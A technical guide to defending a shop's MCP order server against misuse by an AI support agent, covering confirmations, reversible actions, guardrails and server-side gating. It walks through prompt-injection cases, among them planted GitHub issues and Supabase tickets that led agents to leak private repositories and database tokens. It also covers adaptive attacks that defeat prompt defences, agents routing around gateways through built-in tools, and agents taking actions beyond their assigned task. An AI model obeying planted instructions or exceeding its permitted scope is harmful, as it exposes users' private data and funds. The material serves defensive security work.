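The third step depends on how the developer wrote the task. A task that checks permissions only once, at the start, may run to the end despite a block. The refund task should confirm before each payment that the principal still has access. Then, if the block arrives after payment 23, the task won't send the other 37 refunds, but the shop has to recover the first 23 some other way.

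## Human confirmation and reversible actions

The block on `staff-217` came too late to stop the first 23 refunds. The shop could have asked the worker to confirm before any money moved, or delayed each payment so that somebody could cancel it.

### A question in the middle of a refund

Suppose the shop wants a worker to confirm every refund above £100. The agent requests £150 on order 10517, the espresso machine, because its grinder is broken. The order server doesn't pay yet. It replies with a question:

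```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_refund": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund £150.00 on order 10517 (espresso machine)?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
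            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "<protected string>"
  }
}
```

SupportDesk shows the question to the worker, who agrees. It then repeats the original call under a new `id`, with the unchanged `requestState` and this answer:

```json
"inputResponses": {
  "confirm_refund": {
    "action": "accept",
    "content": { "confirm": true }
  }
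}
```

The server should issue the refund only if `action` is `accept` and `confirm` is true, because a worker can submit the form with the box unticked. The other actions are `decline`, for a refusal, and `cancel`, for closing the dialog without choosing. The schema shouldn't give `confirm` a default of true. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), clients that support defaults should pre-fill the form with them, so a worker who submitted the form without reading it would approve the refund.

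A server must not send this question to a client that hasn't declared support for elicitation. The order server should refuse large refund requests from such clients. If it skipped the question for them, anyone could avoid confirmation by leaving elicitation out of the request's metadata.

### What "accept" tells the server

The client writes the answer, and the server receives the same few lines in all of these cases:

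- the worker read the question and agreed;
- the worker clicked without reading it;
- the host answers such questions automatically;
- a thief with the worker's token wrote the answer in a script.

Model Context Protocol requires clients to let users review their answers before sending them, but the server can't tell whether a client did. The protection on `requestState` doesn't cover those answers.

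A form still helps if the host is honest and the agent has made a mistake. A worker who asked for a £15 refund can stop an agent that requested £150. The form can also stop an agent misled by prompt injection, as long as the host shows the question to the worker and doesn't let the model answer it.

Since the July 2026 revision, servers may prompt users only while processing a client's request. Model Context Protocol says this means a user never gets a prompt "out of nowhere". But a steered agent's call can also trigger a prompt, and a busy worker may assume the prompt is part of their current task.

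### Confirming on the shop's own page

In URL mode, the server sends a link, and the user completes the interaction on a web page outside the client. The specification requires this mode for passwords, payment details and other secrets. The shop can use it for large refunds as well:

1. The order server saves the proposed refund under a random ID, with the worker's account, the order, the amount and an expiry time. It replies with a link such as `https://orders.shop.example/approve/apr_8v3k`.
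2. SupportDesk shows the worker the full link and asks whether to open it.
3. The worker opens the page in a browser and signs in. The page shows the refund from the server's own record.
4. The worker presses "Approve", and the page saves the decision in the shop's database.
5. SupportDesk repeats the call. The server looks up the decision and pays if it finds an approval.

SupportDesk still sends `"action": "accept"` with its retry, but in URL mode this means only that the user agreed to open the link. An order server that treated it as approval of the refund would be no better protected than if it had used a form.

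The approval page gives the server evidence that doesn't depend on the client's word, but only under four conditions:

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The worker signs in on the page | Anyone who has the link can approve the refund |
| The page shows the exact refund | The worker relies on the agent's description of it |
| The approval covers one worker and one set of arguments, once | The worker approves £20 and the agent retries with £190 |
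| The agent can't control the browser | The agent opens the page and presses "Approve" |

The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from sending links that give access without a login, since a malicious client could use one to impersonate the user. It also requires the server to check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request. In the specification's example, Alice starts connecting her account to an outside service and tricks Bob into finishing the login. The server then stores Bob's credentials under Alice's account. The order server can prevent a similar attack by checking that the user ID in the worker's token matches the one in the browser's login.

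The browser condition is the hardest for the shop to enforce. Under the specification, clients are supposed to open the page where neither they nor the model can inspect it, but the server can't check that they do. An agent that controls the worker's ordinary browser may find the shop's login still active. The shop could require the worker to touch a hardware security key for each approval, or to approve on a phone the agent can't reach.

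None of this helps if the worker is the attacker, so the page should require approval from a different person, such as a supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from the approval, and a worker refunding a friend's order benefits.

### Annotations can prompt the client to ask

A host can also ask the user before it sends a call. The server can influence that decision through tool annotations, which it publishes in its tool list. There are four hints about behaviour:

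| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible response by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something | true | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | true | Check the result for untrusted content |

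The defaults describe the worst case, so a tool without annotations should get the most careful treatment. Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in March that, in practice, clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults, and developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction. It also wrote that annotations "aren't enforcement". Even if the order server marks `refund_order` as destructive, a script can call it without showing anyone a warning, so the server's own checks have to work as if the annotation didn't exist.

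Even a truthful annotation can mislead a client. `export_customers` changes no order or customer record, so a developer could reasonably set its `readOnlyHint` to true. A client that trusts the shop's server might then run the server's most damaging tool without asking the user. None of the four hints covers the disclosure of private data. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a proposal to add annotations about trust and sensitivity, but it was still a draft in March.

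In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compared these hints with their own ratings of how far each tool's effects can be undone. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, with the hints more cautious for 85 and less cautious for 33. The ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, and when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, only 75 matched exactly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about any particular tool, though it makes sense that four true-or-false hints can't describe how to recover from a mistake.

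### How well people review the prompts

A worker's genuine answer protects the shop only if the worker notices that something is wrong. The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

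Anthropic used the result to promote its own automatic reviewer, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. A support worker might be more careful with the shop's money, but might also see far more prompts than the testers did.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones, and 12 of them allowed the agent to delete an old timesheet permanently. The share falls to 32.4% if we exclude a phone call to an airport, which most people approved and which would have done little harm.

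Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked less than the group that had to review every action, but the comparison is not fully randomized because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately after the random assignment.

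The content of the approval screen seems to matter. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
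|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With so few people in each group, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The volunteers also knew they were reviewing an agent's requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. A worker who sees one bad refund in a thousand will probably be less alert.

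The order server can show only part of what the better confirmation screens show, because it doesn't have the worker's original instructions or the agent's calls to other servers. It does have the exact refund and its own records, so its page could show "This is the third refund to this card today".

People often fail to notice that an agent is working against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks with agents the researchers had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. The warnings that worked best interrupted the task and were easy to verify. For the shop, this favours a page that shows the refund next to the item's price, so the worker can compare them without opening another program.

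### The cost of asking too often

Asking people to confirm actions takes time. If the support team makes 300 refunds a day and each confirmation takes 33 seconds, confirming them all takes two and three-quarter hours. If only 30 refunds are above £100 and the server requests confirmation only for those, it takes about 17 minutes.

Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, which may include some of the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

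Approval fatigue could therefore make a server that asks about everything less safe than one that asks rarely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion for coding agents, using a model in which each request tires the reviewer. It didn't test the model on people, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this conclusion.

The shop can measure whether its workers still read the prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors. The order server could occasionally ask a worker to approve a fake £150 refund on a £12 toaster, with no money sent if the worker approves. If workers often approved these fake refunds, the shop would have reason to ask for approval less often or improve the page.

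### Limiting harm without a question

Some designs leave time to correct a mistake, so they don't depend on a worker spotting it at the moment of the call.

A dry run shows what a call would do without doing it. It helps an honest agent find its own mistakes, but an agent can skip it, and the data may change between the dry run and the real call.

A staged commit splits an action into two tool calls so that the action carried out is the one previewed. One tool, `prepare_refund`, checks the request, stores it and returns an ID. Another, `commit_refund`, accepts only that ID, so the agent can't change the amount between the two calls. An injected agent can call both tools, so staging needs a check between them. For example, the agent that misread "sort out the cracked kettles" would have to stage its sixty refunds first, and a supervisor could see them as one request for £2,310.

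With a delay, the server accepts the refund but waits an hour before sending it to the payment provider. If the shop blocks `staff-217` within that hour, it can cancel all the refunds still waiting, including the first 23. *CoAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to several agents working together. Its software treats payments and external emails as unrecoverable and holds them until the agents ahead in the order have finished.

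A delay protects the shop only if somebody looks at the waiting refunds. The server can't send the worker an elicitation half an hour after the call has ended, so it has to notify them by email or through the shop's own website.

Soft deletion hides a record immediately but erases it only after a set period. Railway now deletes volumes this way. The shop should not give agents a tool that erases soft-deleted records early or shortens the period.

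Restorable versions keep the old value whenever a tool changes something. *CoAgent* has developers write each tool in three parts. The first saves what an undo will need, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. The save must come first because a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it.

Restoring an old version can destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also removed edits somebody had made after the agent's change. The order server should restore a record automatically only if nobody has changed it since, and otherwise ask a person to combine the versions. An undo tool needs the same checks as any other tool, since an attacker could use it to cancel genuine refunds.

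The server should tell callers how long they have to undo an action. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each call return an "undo context" with the time limit and other constraints. For a delayed refund, the order server could return `"cancel_before": "2026-10-07T11:04:31Z"`.

### Which of the shop's actions can it undo?

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the caller must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The table applies these conditions to the order server, with two extra tools for changing an address and deleting a report.

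| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | Restore the saved address | A parcel already sent to the wrong place |
| Delete a report | Restore it before the final erasure | Work delayed while it was missing |
| Refund, before the provider pays | Cancel it | A customer who expected the money |
| Refund, after the provider pays | Ask the customer to return the money or charge them again | A loss if the customer refuses |
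| Export the customer list | Delete the file before anyone downloads it | Nothing, if the server kept the only copy |
| Export the customer list, after a download | Not possible | Copies outside the shop's control |

Recovering a refund after it has been paid compensates for the payment but doesn't undo it. The shop may get its £150 back, but it needs the customer's cooperation, and the customer will have had an unexpected charge or an awkward email. The shop can avoid most of this by waiting before it pays refunds.

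No delay or backup can reverse a completed disclosure. A backup protects the shop against losing data, but in a leak the shop still has its data and somebody else has a copy. Once `export_customers` has returned the list, the text may be in the model's context, the host's logs and an attacker's mailbox, and deleting the original file leaves those copies in place.

A supervisor's review is therefore more useful for the export than for a refund the shop can still cancel. `export_customers` could prepare the file and hold it on the server until a supervisor approves the release on the shop's own page. Ordinary reads can't work this way, because a support agent needs to see orders immediately and nobody could review every search. Each result permanently discloses a little data to the host, so the shop has to rely on the ownership checks and the limit on how many customers' records one principal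 can receive.

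## Server-side gating compared with client-side guardrails

All the checks described so far run after a call reaches the shop. SupportDesk could also refuse to send a harmful call. A client-side guardrail is a check in the model, client or host that is meant to stop a harmful call before the client sends it. Server-side gating means the checks that the server, or a gateway its operator runs, makes when a call arrives.

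### How client-side guardrails work

Most tests of guardrails use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024). An agent does banking, travel or office tasks with simulated tools, and some tool results contain injected instructions. Researchers report attack success (how often the agent does what the attacker wanted) and task success (how often it completes the user's task). With no defence, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack and carried out 48% of the injected ones. A weak model can look safe if judged only by attack success. Command-R+ carried out under 1% of the injected tasks but completed only 25% of the ordinary ones.

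The guardrail closest to the source of the problem is model training, in which developers teach the model to follow its user and ignore instructions in tool results. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), extra training of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, cut attack success on AgentDojo's easiest tasks from 4.24% to zero. However, the model completed only 28% of the user's tasks under attack, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents. Newer models resist attacks better without extra help, but unevenly. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models against eight attacks based on real incidents. Some models refused all of them, one refused only 38%, and the most expensive refused half. With only eight attacks, each one changes a model's score by more than 12 percentage points.

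Prompting defences add text around tool results. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after each result. Injection classifiers are separate models that check each tool result for planted instructions, and the host can stop the agent if they find any.

Permission prompts let the user refuse a call, but people often approve calls they should refuse. Tool allowlists limit which tools the model can use. The host can have a language model choose the tools for each task before the agent starts, but the list doesn't restrict the arguments. If `refund_order` is allowed for a complaint about one kettle, the agent can use it on any order.

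### Privilege policies and separated models

Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, adds rules about arguments. Suppose a worker asks SupportDesk to refund the kettle on order 10482. With Progent, the host would proceed like this:

1. A language model writes a policy for the task. It might allow `read_order` and `refund_order`, both only for order 10482.
2. After each tool result, the model can propose a new policy. For example, once the agent knows the price, it can limit the refund to £38.50.
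3. Ordinary software compares the two policies. It applies a narrower policy automatically, but a broader one needs approval.
4. Before each call, ordinary software checks the tool and arguments against the current policy. It blocks any call that no rule allows.

A policy can change automatically only if the new version allows no calls that the old one blocked. A planted note might lead the model to propose a policy that adds `export_customers`, but that change would need approval because it allows a new call.

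CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", prevents untrusted text from influencing the plan at all. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes the plan from the user's request, and a second model without tools processes untrusted data. For the kettle, the first model might write this program:

```python
order = read_order("10482")
refund_order("10482", order.total)
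```

The note on the order can't add a third line to the program, because the program is written before anything reads the note. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call, so it can block a payment if the recipient's address came from an untrusted document.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a modest drop in completed tasks, and Shi and colleagues say that developers have to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL.

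Both designs work best when the user says exactly what to do. If a worker says "do whatever the customer's email asks", the email has to influence the plan. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the request specified everything.

### What happens when attackers adapt

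The table shows attack success on AgentDojo for fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed attack uses the same wording against every defence, while an adaptive attacker changes the wording until something works, as a real attacker would.

| Guardrail | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% | A little extra text |
| PIGuard, a classifier, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.0% (below 10% without it) | 8.2% | Task success falls from 89.5% to 54.4% |
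| Progent with GPT-4o | 1.0% (39.9% without it) | Slightly higher | Similar task success, and 6% of policy changes need approval |

The rows come from different experiments, so they don't rank the guardrails precisely. The prompting results are from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which human testers also found hundreds of successful attacks against the two defences. A host developer who relied on the 1% figure would have been badly misled.

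The classifier resisted adaptive attacks better, but it prevented DeepSeek-v4-Pro from completing about two in five of the tasks it could otherwise do. Few support teams would accept that loss. Shi and colleagues also found that three other classifiers missed attacks and raised false alarms on AgentDojo.

The test understates Progent's protection because it approved every broader policy automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success fell to zero. However, Progent's developers chose the three kinds of adaptive attack themselves, and the test used GPT-4o, an old model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) provides a partial check from a competing project. In that comparison, Progent stopped every attack using handwritten policies, and the agent still completed about 60% of banking tasks and 88% of office tasks under attack. The competing system performed about equally well.

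### What each kind of check can do

| | Client-side guardrail | Server-side gating |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The user's request, the conversation, what the agent has read, calls to other servers | The call, the token, the shop's records, earlier calls to this server |
| Whom it binds | Agents in hosts that run it | Every caller that has no other route to the shop's systems |
| Who can switch it off | The host's developer, the user, sometimes the agent | The operator, or a developer who can change the server |
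| What it can stop | A call the user didn't want, even if the user has permission to make it | A call beyond the user's permissions, a false claim about an order, an excessive total |
| Who pays for a missed attack | Often the shop, which didn't choose the guardrail | The shop and its customers |
| Who pays for a false alarm | The user, whose task fails | The user, and the shop if a customer has to wait |

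Both kinds of check fail if the agent has another way to perform the same action. Kodathala tested two agent programs that had a gateway for sensitive actions but kept their own built-in tools for files, commands and the web. The model used the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, because calls to built-in tools don't go through the proxy.

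### Why a server can't rely on the caller's guardrails

The argument has three premises:

1. A guardrail affects only the calls that pass through the software running it.
2. Some callers don't run it. A thief can send requests from a script, and an honest user may have switched it off.
3. Nothing in an MCP request proves that a guardrail approved the call.

It follows that the order server can't treat a call as safe because SupportDesk normally has guardrails.

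The second premise depends on how the shop deploys the agent. If the shop ran the agent on its own machine, kept the token there and accepted calls only from that machine, every call would pass through the client-side guardrails. This setup could suit an internal tool, though a break-in on that machine would remove the protection. It wouldn't suit a server that customers can connect to their own assistants.

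The third premise could also change if hosts could prove which software they were running. The order server would then have a reason to trust some calls more than others, but it would still need its own checks for callers without that proof.

### Why a server can't recognise every injected call

Let *r* be the request and *s* everything else the gate can read, such as the order records, the time and earlier calls. The gate's decision is a function *g*(*r*, *s*).

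1. The gate decides only from *r* and *s*.
2. A wanted call and an injected call can have the same *r* and the same *s*.
3. A function gives the same answer for the same inputs.

A product recall and a planted note could each lead an agent to make the same `export_customers` call in the same circumstances, so the server-side gate must allow both calls or refuse both.

This argument also applies to more sophisticated gates. A language model that judged each call would still get the same inputs for the wanted call and the unwanted one. A gate that refused some calls at random would be equally likely to refuse either.

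Gating can still help against prompt injection, because the argument's second premise is often false. An attacker who wants money usually needs it sent to a particular account, and that account appears in the call's arguments. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked one genuine payment to a new recipient. We would expect this kind of mistake from the argument, because a new recipient looks the same whether the user or an attacker chose it.

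Access control in general can't prevent misuse that stays within the policy, a limit that *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) calls the "semantic gap". When a legitimate call and a harmful one both comply with the policy, the operator can refuse both, allow both and limit the damage, or find evidence that distinguishes them.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the original report on the GitHub weakness, describes a demonstration in repositories set up for the purpose:

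1. A user connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's MCP server. The user's account had a public repository and several private ones.
2. The researchers, acting as the attacker, posted an issue with planted instructions in the public repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can post one.
3. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
4. The agent, which ran Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue and then the private repositories. It published what it found in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read.

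The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop requires approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow". Its researchers think careful review would have prevented the leak, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the demonstrated attack needed no bug in the server. The server gave the agent access to private data because it works with the user's account, so the agent used the user's valid access throughout.

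GitHub's server could have identified who wrote the issue and which repositories were private, and detected that one account had read private data shortly before writing to a public repository. But it couldn't have detected that the user had asked only about issues in the public repository. A user who wanted to describe private projects on a public page might produce the same calls.

Giving the agent access to only the public repository would have prevented the loss. The agent might still have followed the planted instructions, but its attempts to read the private repositories would have failed. GitHub already offered tokens limited to a single repository, as a commenter pointed out in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a discussion of the report.

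Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid and proposes a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. The rule suits a host, which can tell where a conversation begins and ends, but a server under the July 2026 revision has no protocol session to apply it to. The rule would also stop a user from copying a fix from one repository to another. Invariant Labs has an interest in the proposal because the rule runs on its own guardrail product.

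### GitHub's later checks on the server

Invariant Labs also wrote that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing its server alone. GitHub has since added server-side checks that address parts of it.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning the arguments of tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. If it finds one, the server blocks the call, though the user can usually override this. The scan could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it probably wouldn't recognise a salary or a plan to move abroad.

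In December, GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, which hides content in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the code there. Lockdown mode would have hidden the planted issue. It relies on GitHub's record of the author's permissions, which the agent can't alter, and doesn't require detecting injections in the text.

The user has to turn lockdown mode on, which for the remote server means having the client send a header. This is acceptable when the user is honest and wants protection from outsiders, but it does not protect against a hostile client, which can leave the header out.

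Lockdown mode also blocks useful text. GitHub says people may need to turn it off for tasks such as sorting issues from all users, which is similar to what the user in the demonstration had asked for. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (August 2026) describes a test by someone who wasn't a collaborator on a repository. The server refused to return an issue even though its author probably had permission to change the code, because it couldn't look up the author's permissions with the tester's token.

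In server versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1, the check kept using the first user's credentials to look up permissions when several users shared a server, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026). Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the server could therefore show later users content that lockdown mode should have hidden.

### The Supabase demonstration

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security firm General Analysis's account of the attack on Supabase. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions. A developer then asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent follows the instructions, reads the private table `integration_tokens` and writes its contents into the ticket. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* notes that customers can see their own tickets, so the attacker can read the contents there.

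The database credential was valid and belonged to `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user can read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) argues that MCP does not bypass these rules, but acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. Both accounts can be true, since the rules were active but `service_role` was exempt from them.

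The server received the SQL for each step, so it could have detected that the agent read a table of secrets and then wrote to a ticket. It didn't have the developer's request, which mentioned only tickets.

Narrower database permissions could have limited the loss. A role that could read only the ticket tables would have kept the secrets from the agent. Willison points out that a read-only role would have stopped the agent from writing the secrets into the ticket. They would still have entered the model's context, however, and if the developer had also connected an email tool, the agent might have emailed them out.

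Supabase had already tried guardrails by having its server wrap query results in warnings against following instructions found in the data. A Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site, that the published attacks then stopped working. The company later concluded that such measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and advised users never to connect agents to production data.

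Supabase's current server offers a read-only mode, which runs SQL as a database user that can't write. The database enforces this restriction, but users turn the mode on by adding `read_only=true` to the server's address in the client's configuration file. An agent that can edit that file may be able to remove the setting. A limit inside the access token would be harder to remove, and Supabase said in September 2025 that it was working on tokens with such limits.

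### Sending the server more evidence

A server could distinguish wanted calls from injected ones more often if the request carried evidence of what the user wanted. The server's operator would need to know who produced that evidence, because a `reason` written by the model is only as trustworthy as the model.

A task-bound token permits one job instead of a general kind of action. For the kettle, its claims might include these, with `task` as a name invented for this example:

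```json
{
  "sub": "staff-217",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example/mcp",
  "task": {
    "tool": "refund_order",
    "order_id": "10482",
    "max_pence": 3850
  }
}
```

The issuer's signature protects these claims, and the token can't be used to call `export_customers`. The weak point is how the issuer learns about the task. If the worker opens the complaint on the shop's own page and assigns it to the agent, the description comes from the worker. If the agent requests the token and describes the task itself, a steered agent can describe the task as an export, and the issuer will sign that false description.

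A signed statement of intent would record what the user asked for, and Kodathala's gateway does something close to this. The user's secret key authenticates each message, and every tool call must refer to the latest authenticated message. An attacker therefore can't pass off a planted note as a message from a manager. But once the worker has sent "refund the kettle", an injected call can refer to that message. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on arguments and call rates constrain an injection that acts with the user's authority.

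The server could compare the message with the call, but it would then have to decide whether "sort out the cracked kettles" covers a refund on order 10517. It would also receive part of the conversation that MCP is designed to keep from servers. A task-bound token reveals less and is easier to check.

Errico and colleagues propose tracking provenance, the record of where data came from, across an agent's whole workflow. A host built like CaMeL already does this internally, so it could send the order server labels showing that the order number came from the worker and the amount from `read_order`. The model can't alter these labels because ordinary software writes them, but anyone who writes their own client can invent them.

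The server can also keep provenance records of its own, such as when it returned a customer's note to `staff-217`'s agent.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Could a steered model forge it? | Could a dishonest client forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A `reason` argument | The model | Yes | Yes |
| A user's authenticated message | Whoever holds the user's key | Only if it can reach the key | Yes, if it holds the key |
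| A token for a task the agent described | The issuer, from the agent's description | It can supply a false description | It can supply a false description |
| A token for a task chosen on the shop's page | The issuer, from the worker's choice | Only if it can control the worker's browser | Only if it can control the worker's browser |
| Provenance labels from the host | The host's software | No | Yes |
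| The server's record of what it returned | The server | No | No |

The third column matters most when the user and host are honest, and the fourth matters most when they may not be. Even genuine evidence helps only if it differs between the two calls. For example, if a worker asks the agent to deal with all of today's complaints, an injected refund may fit within that broad task.

### Where responsibility should lie

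Some experts place responsibility with the people who build and run the agent. Invariant Labs argues that a server can't fix a weakness in how an agent combines trusted tools with untrusted text. A Hacker News commenter found it odd to treat Supabase's MCP server as the security boundary, and proposed that one model context read the tickets and another run the SQL, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. The strongest reason for this view is that the server did what a valid credential allowed, and only the host has both the user's request and the text that redirected the agent.

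Kodathala places the permission decision outside the agent's environment, because an attacker who compromises the agent also compromises any permission system inside the same process. It also makes sense for the shop to control access, since the shop would lose the money or the customer list, and it can limit what each credential permits without help from the host's developer.

Most of the participants have a stake in the answer. Invariant Labs sells guardrails for agents, Supabase and GitHub run servers, and Kodathala built the gateway he recommends.

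The host's developer is better placed to stop an agent from obeying instructions planted in a ticket, while the server's operator is better placed to limit what the agent can do if it obeys. In both demonstrations the agent had far more access than its task needed, so a narrower credential could have prevented the loss, as could a better host. Users share some responsibility for granting broad access, but they can choose only from the permissions the operator offers, and they tend to accept the default.

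### Dividing the work on the order server

Here is how the two kinds of check could work together, assuming that SupportDesk adopts a policy system like Progent and the shop uses the limits described earlier:

| Event | Guardrail in SupportDesk | Order server |
|---|---|---|
| A planted note requests the customer list | Blocks the call, because the refund task doesn't include an export | Holds the file until a supervisor approves it |
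| The agent refunds the wrong £38.50 kettle | Can compare the order with the worker's request | Allows the refund, but the shop can cancel it during the delay |
| The agent splits a £380 refund in two | May block the second call if the task covers one refund | Refuses the second call because of the daily total |
| A thief sends refunds from a script | Doesn't run | Refuses anything above the daily total |
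| The agent reads an order and emails the address to a stranger | Can block the email | Has no record of the email |

The wrong kettle and the email are the cases in which the shop depends most on SupportDesk.

The shop should therefore consider guardrails when it chooses a host for its staff, and ask whether the developer has tested them against adaptive attacks. Good guardrails should reduce harmful calls and interruptions for supervisors. But they don't justify raising the £200 daily total, because a thief could call the server from a script that has no guardrails.
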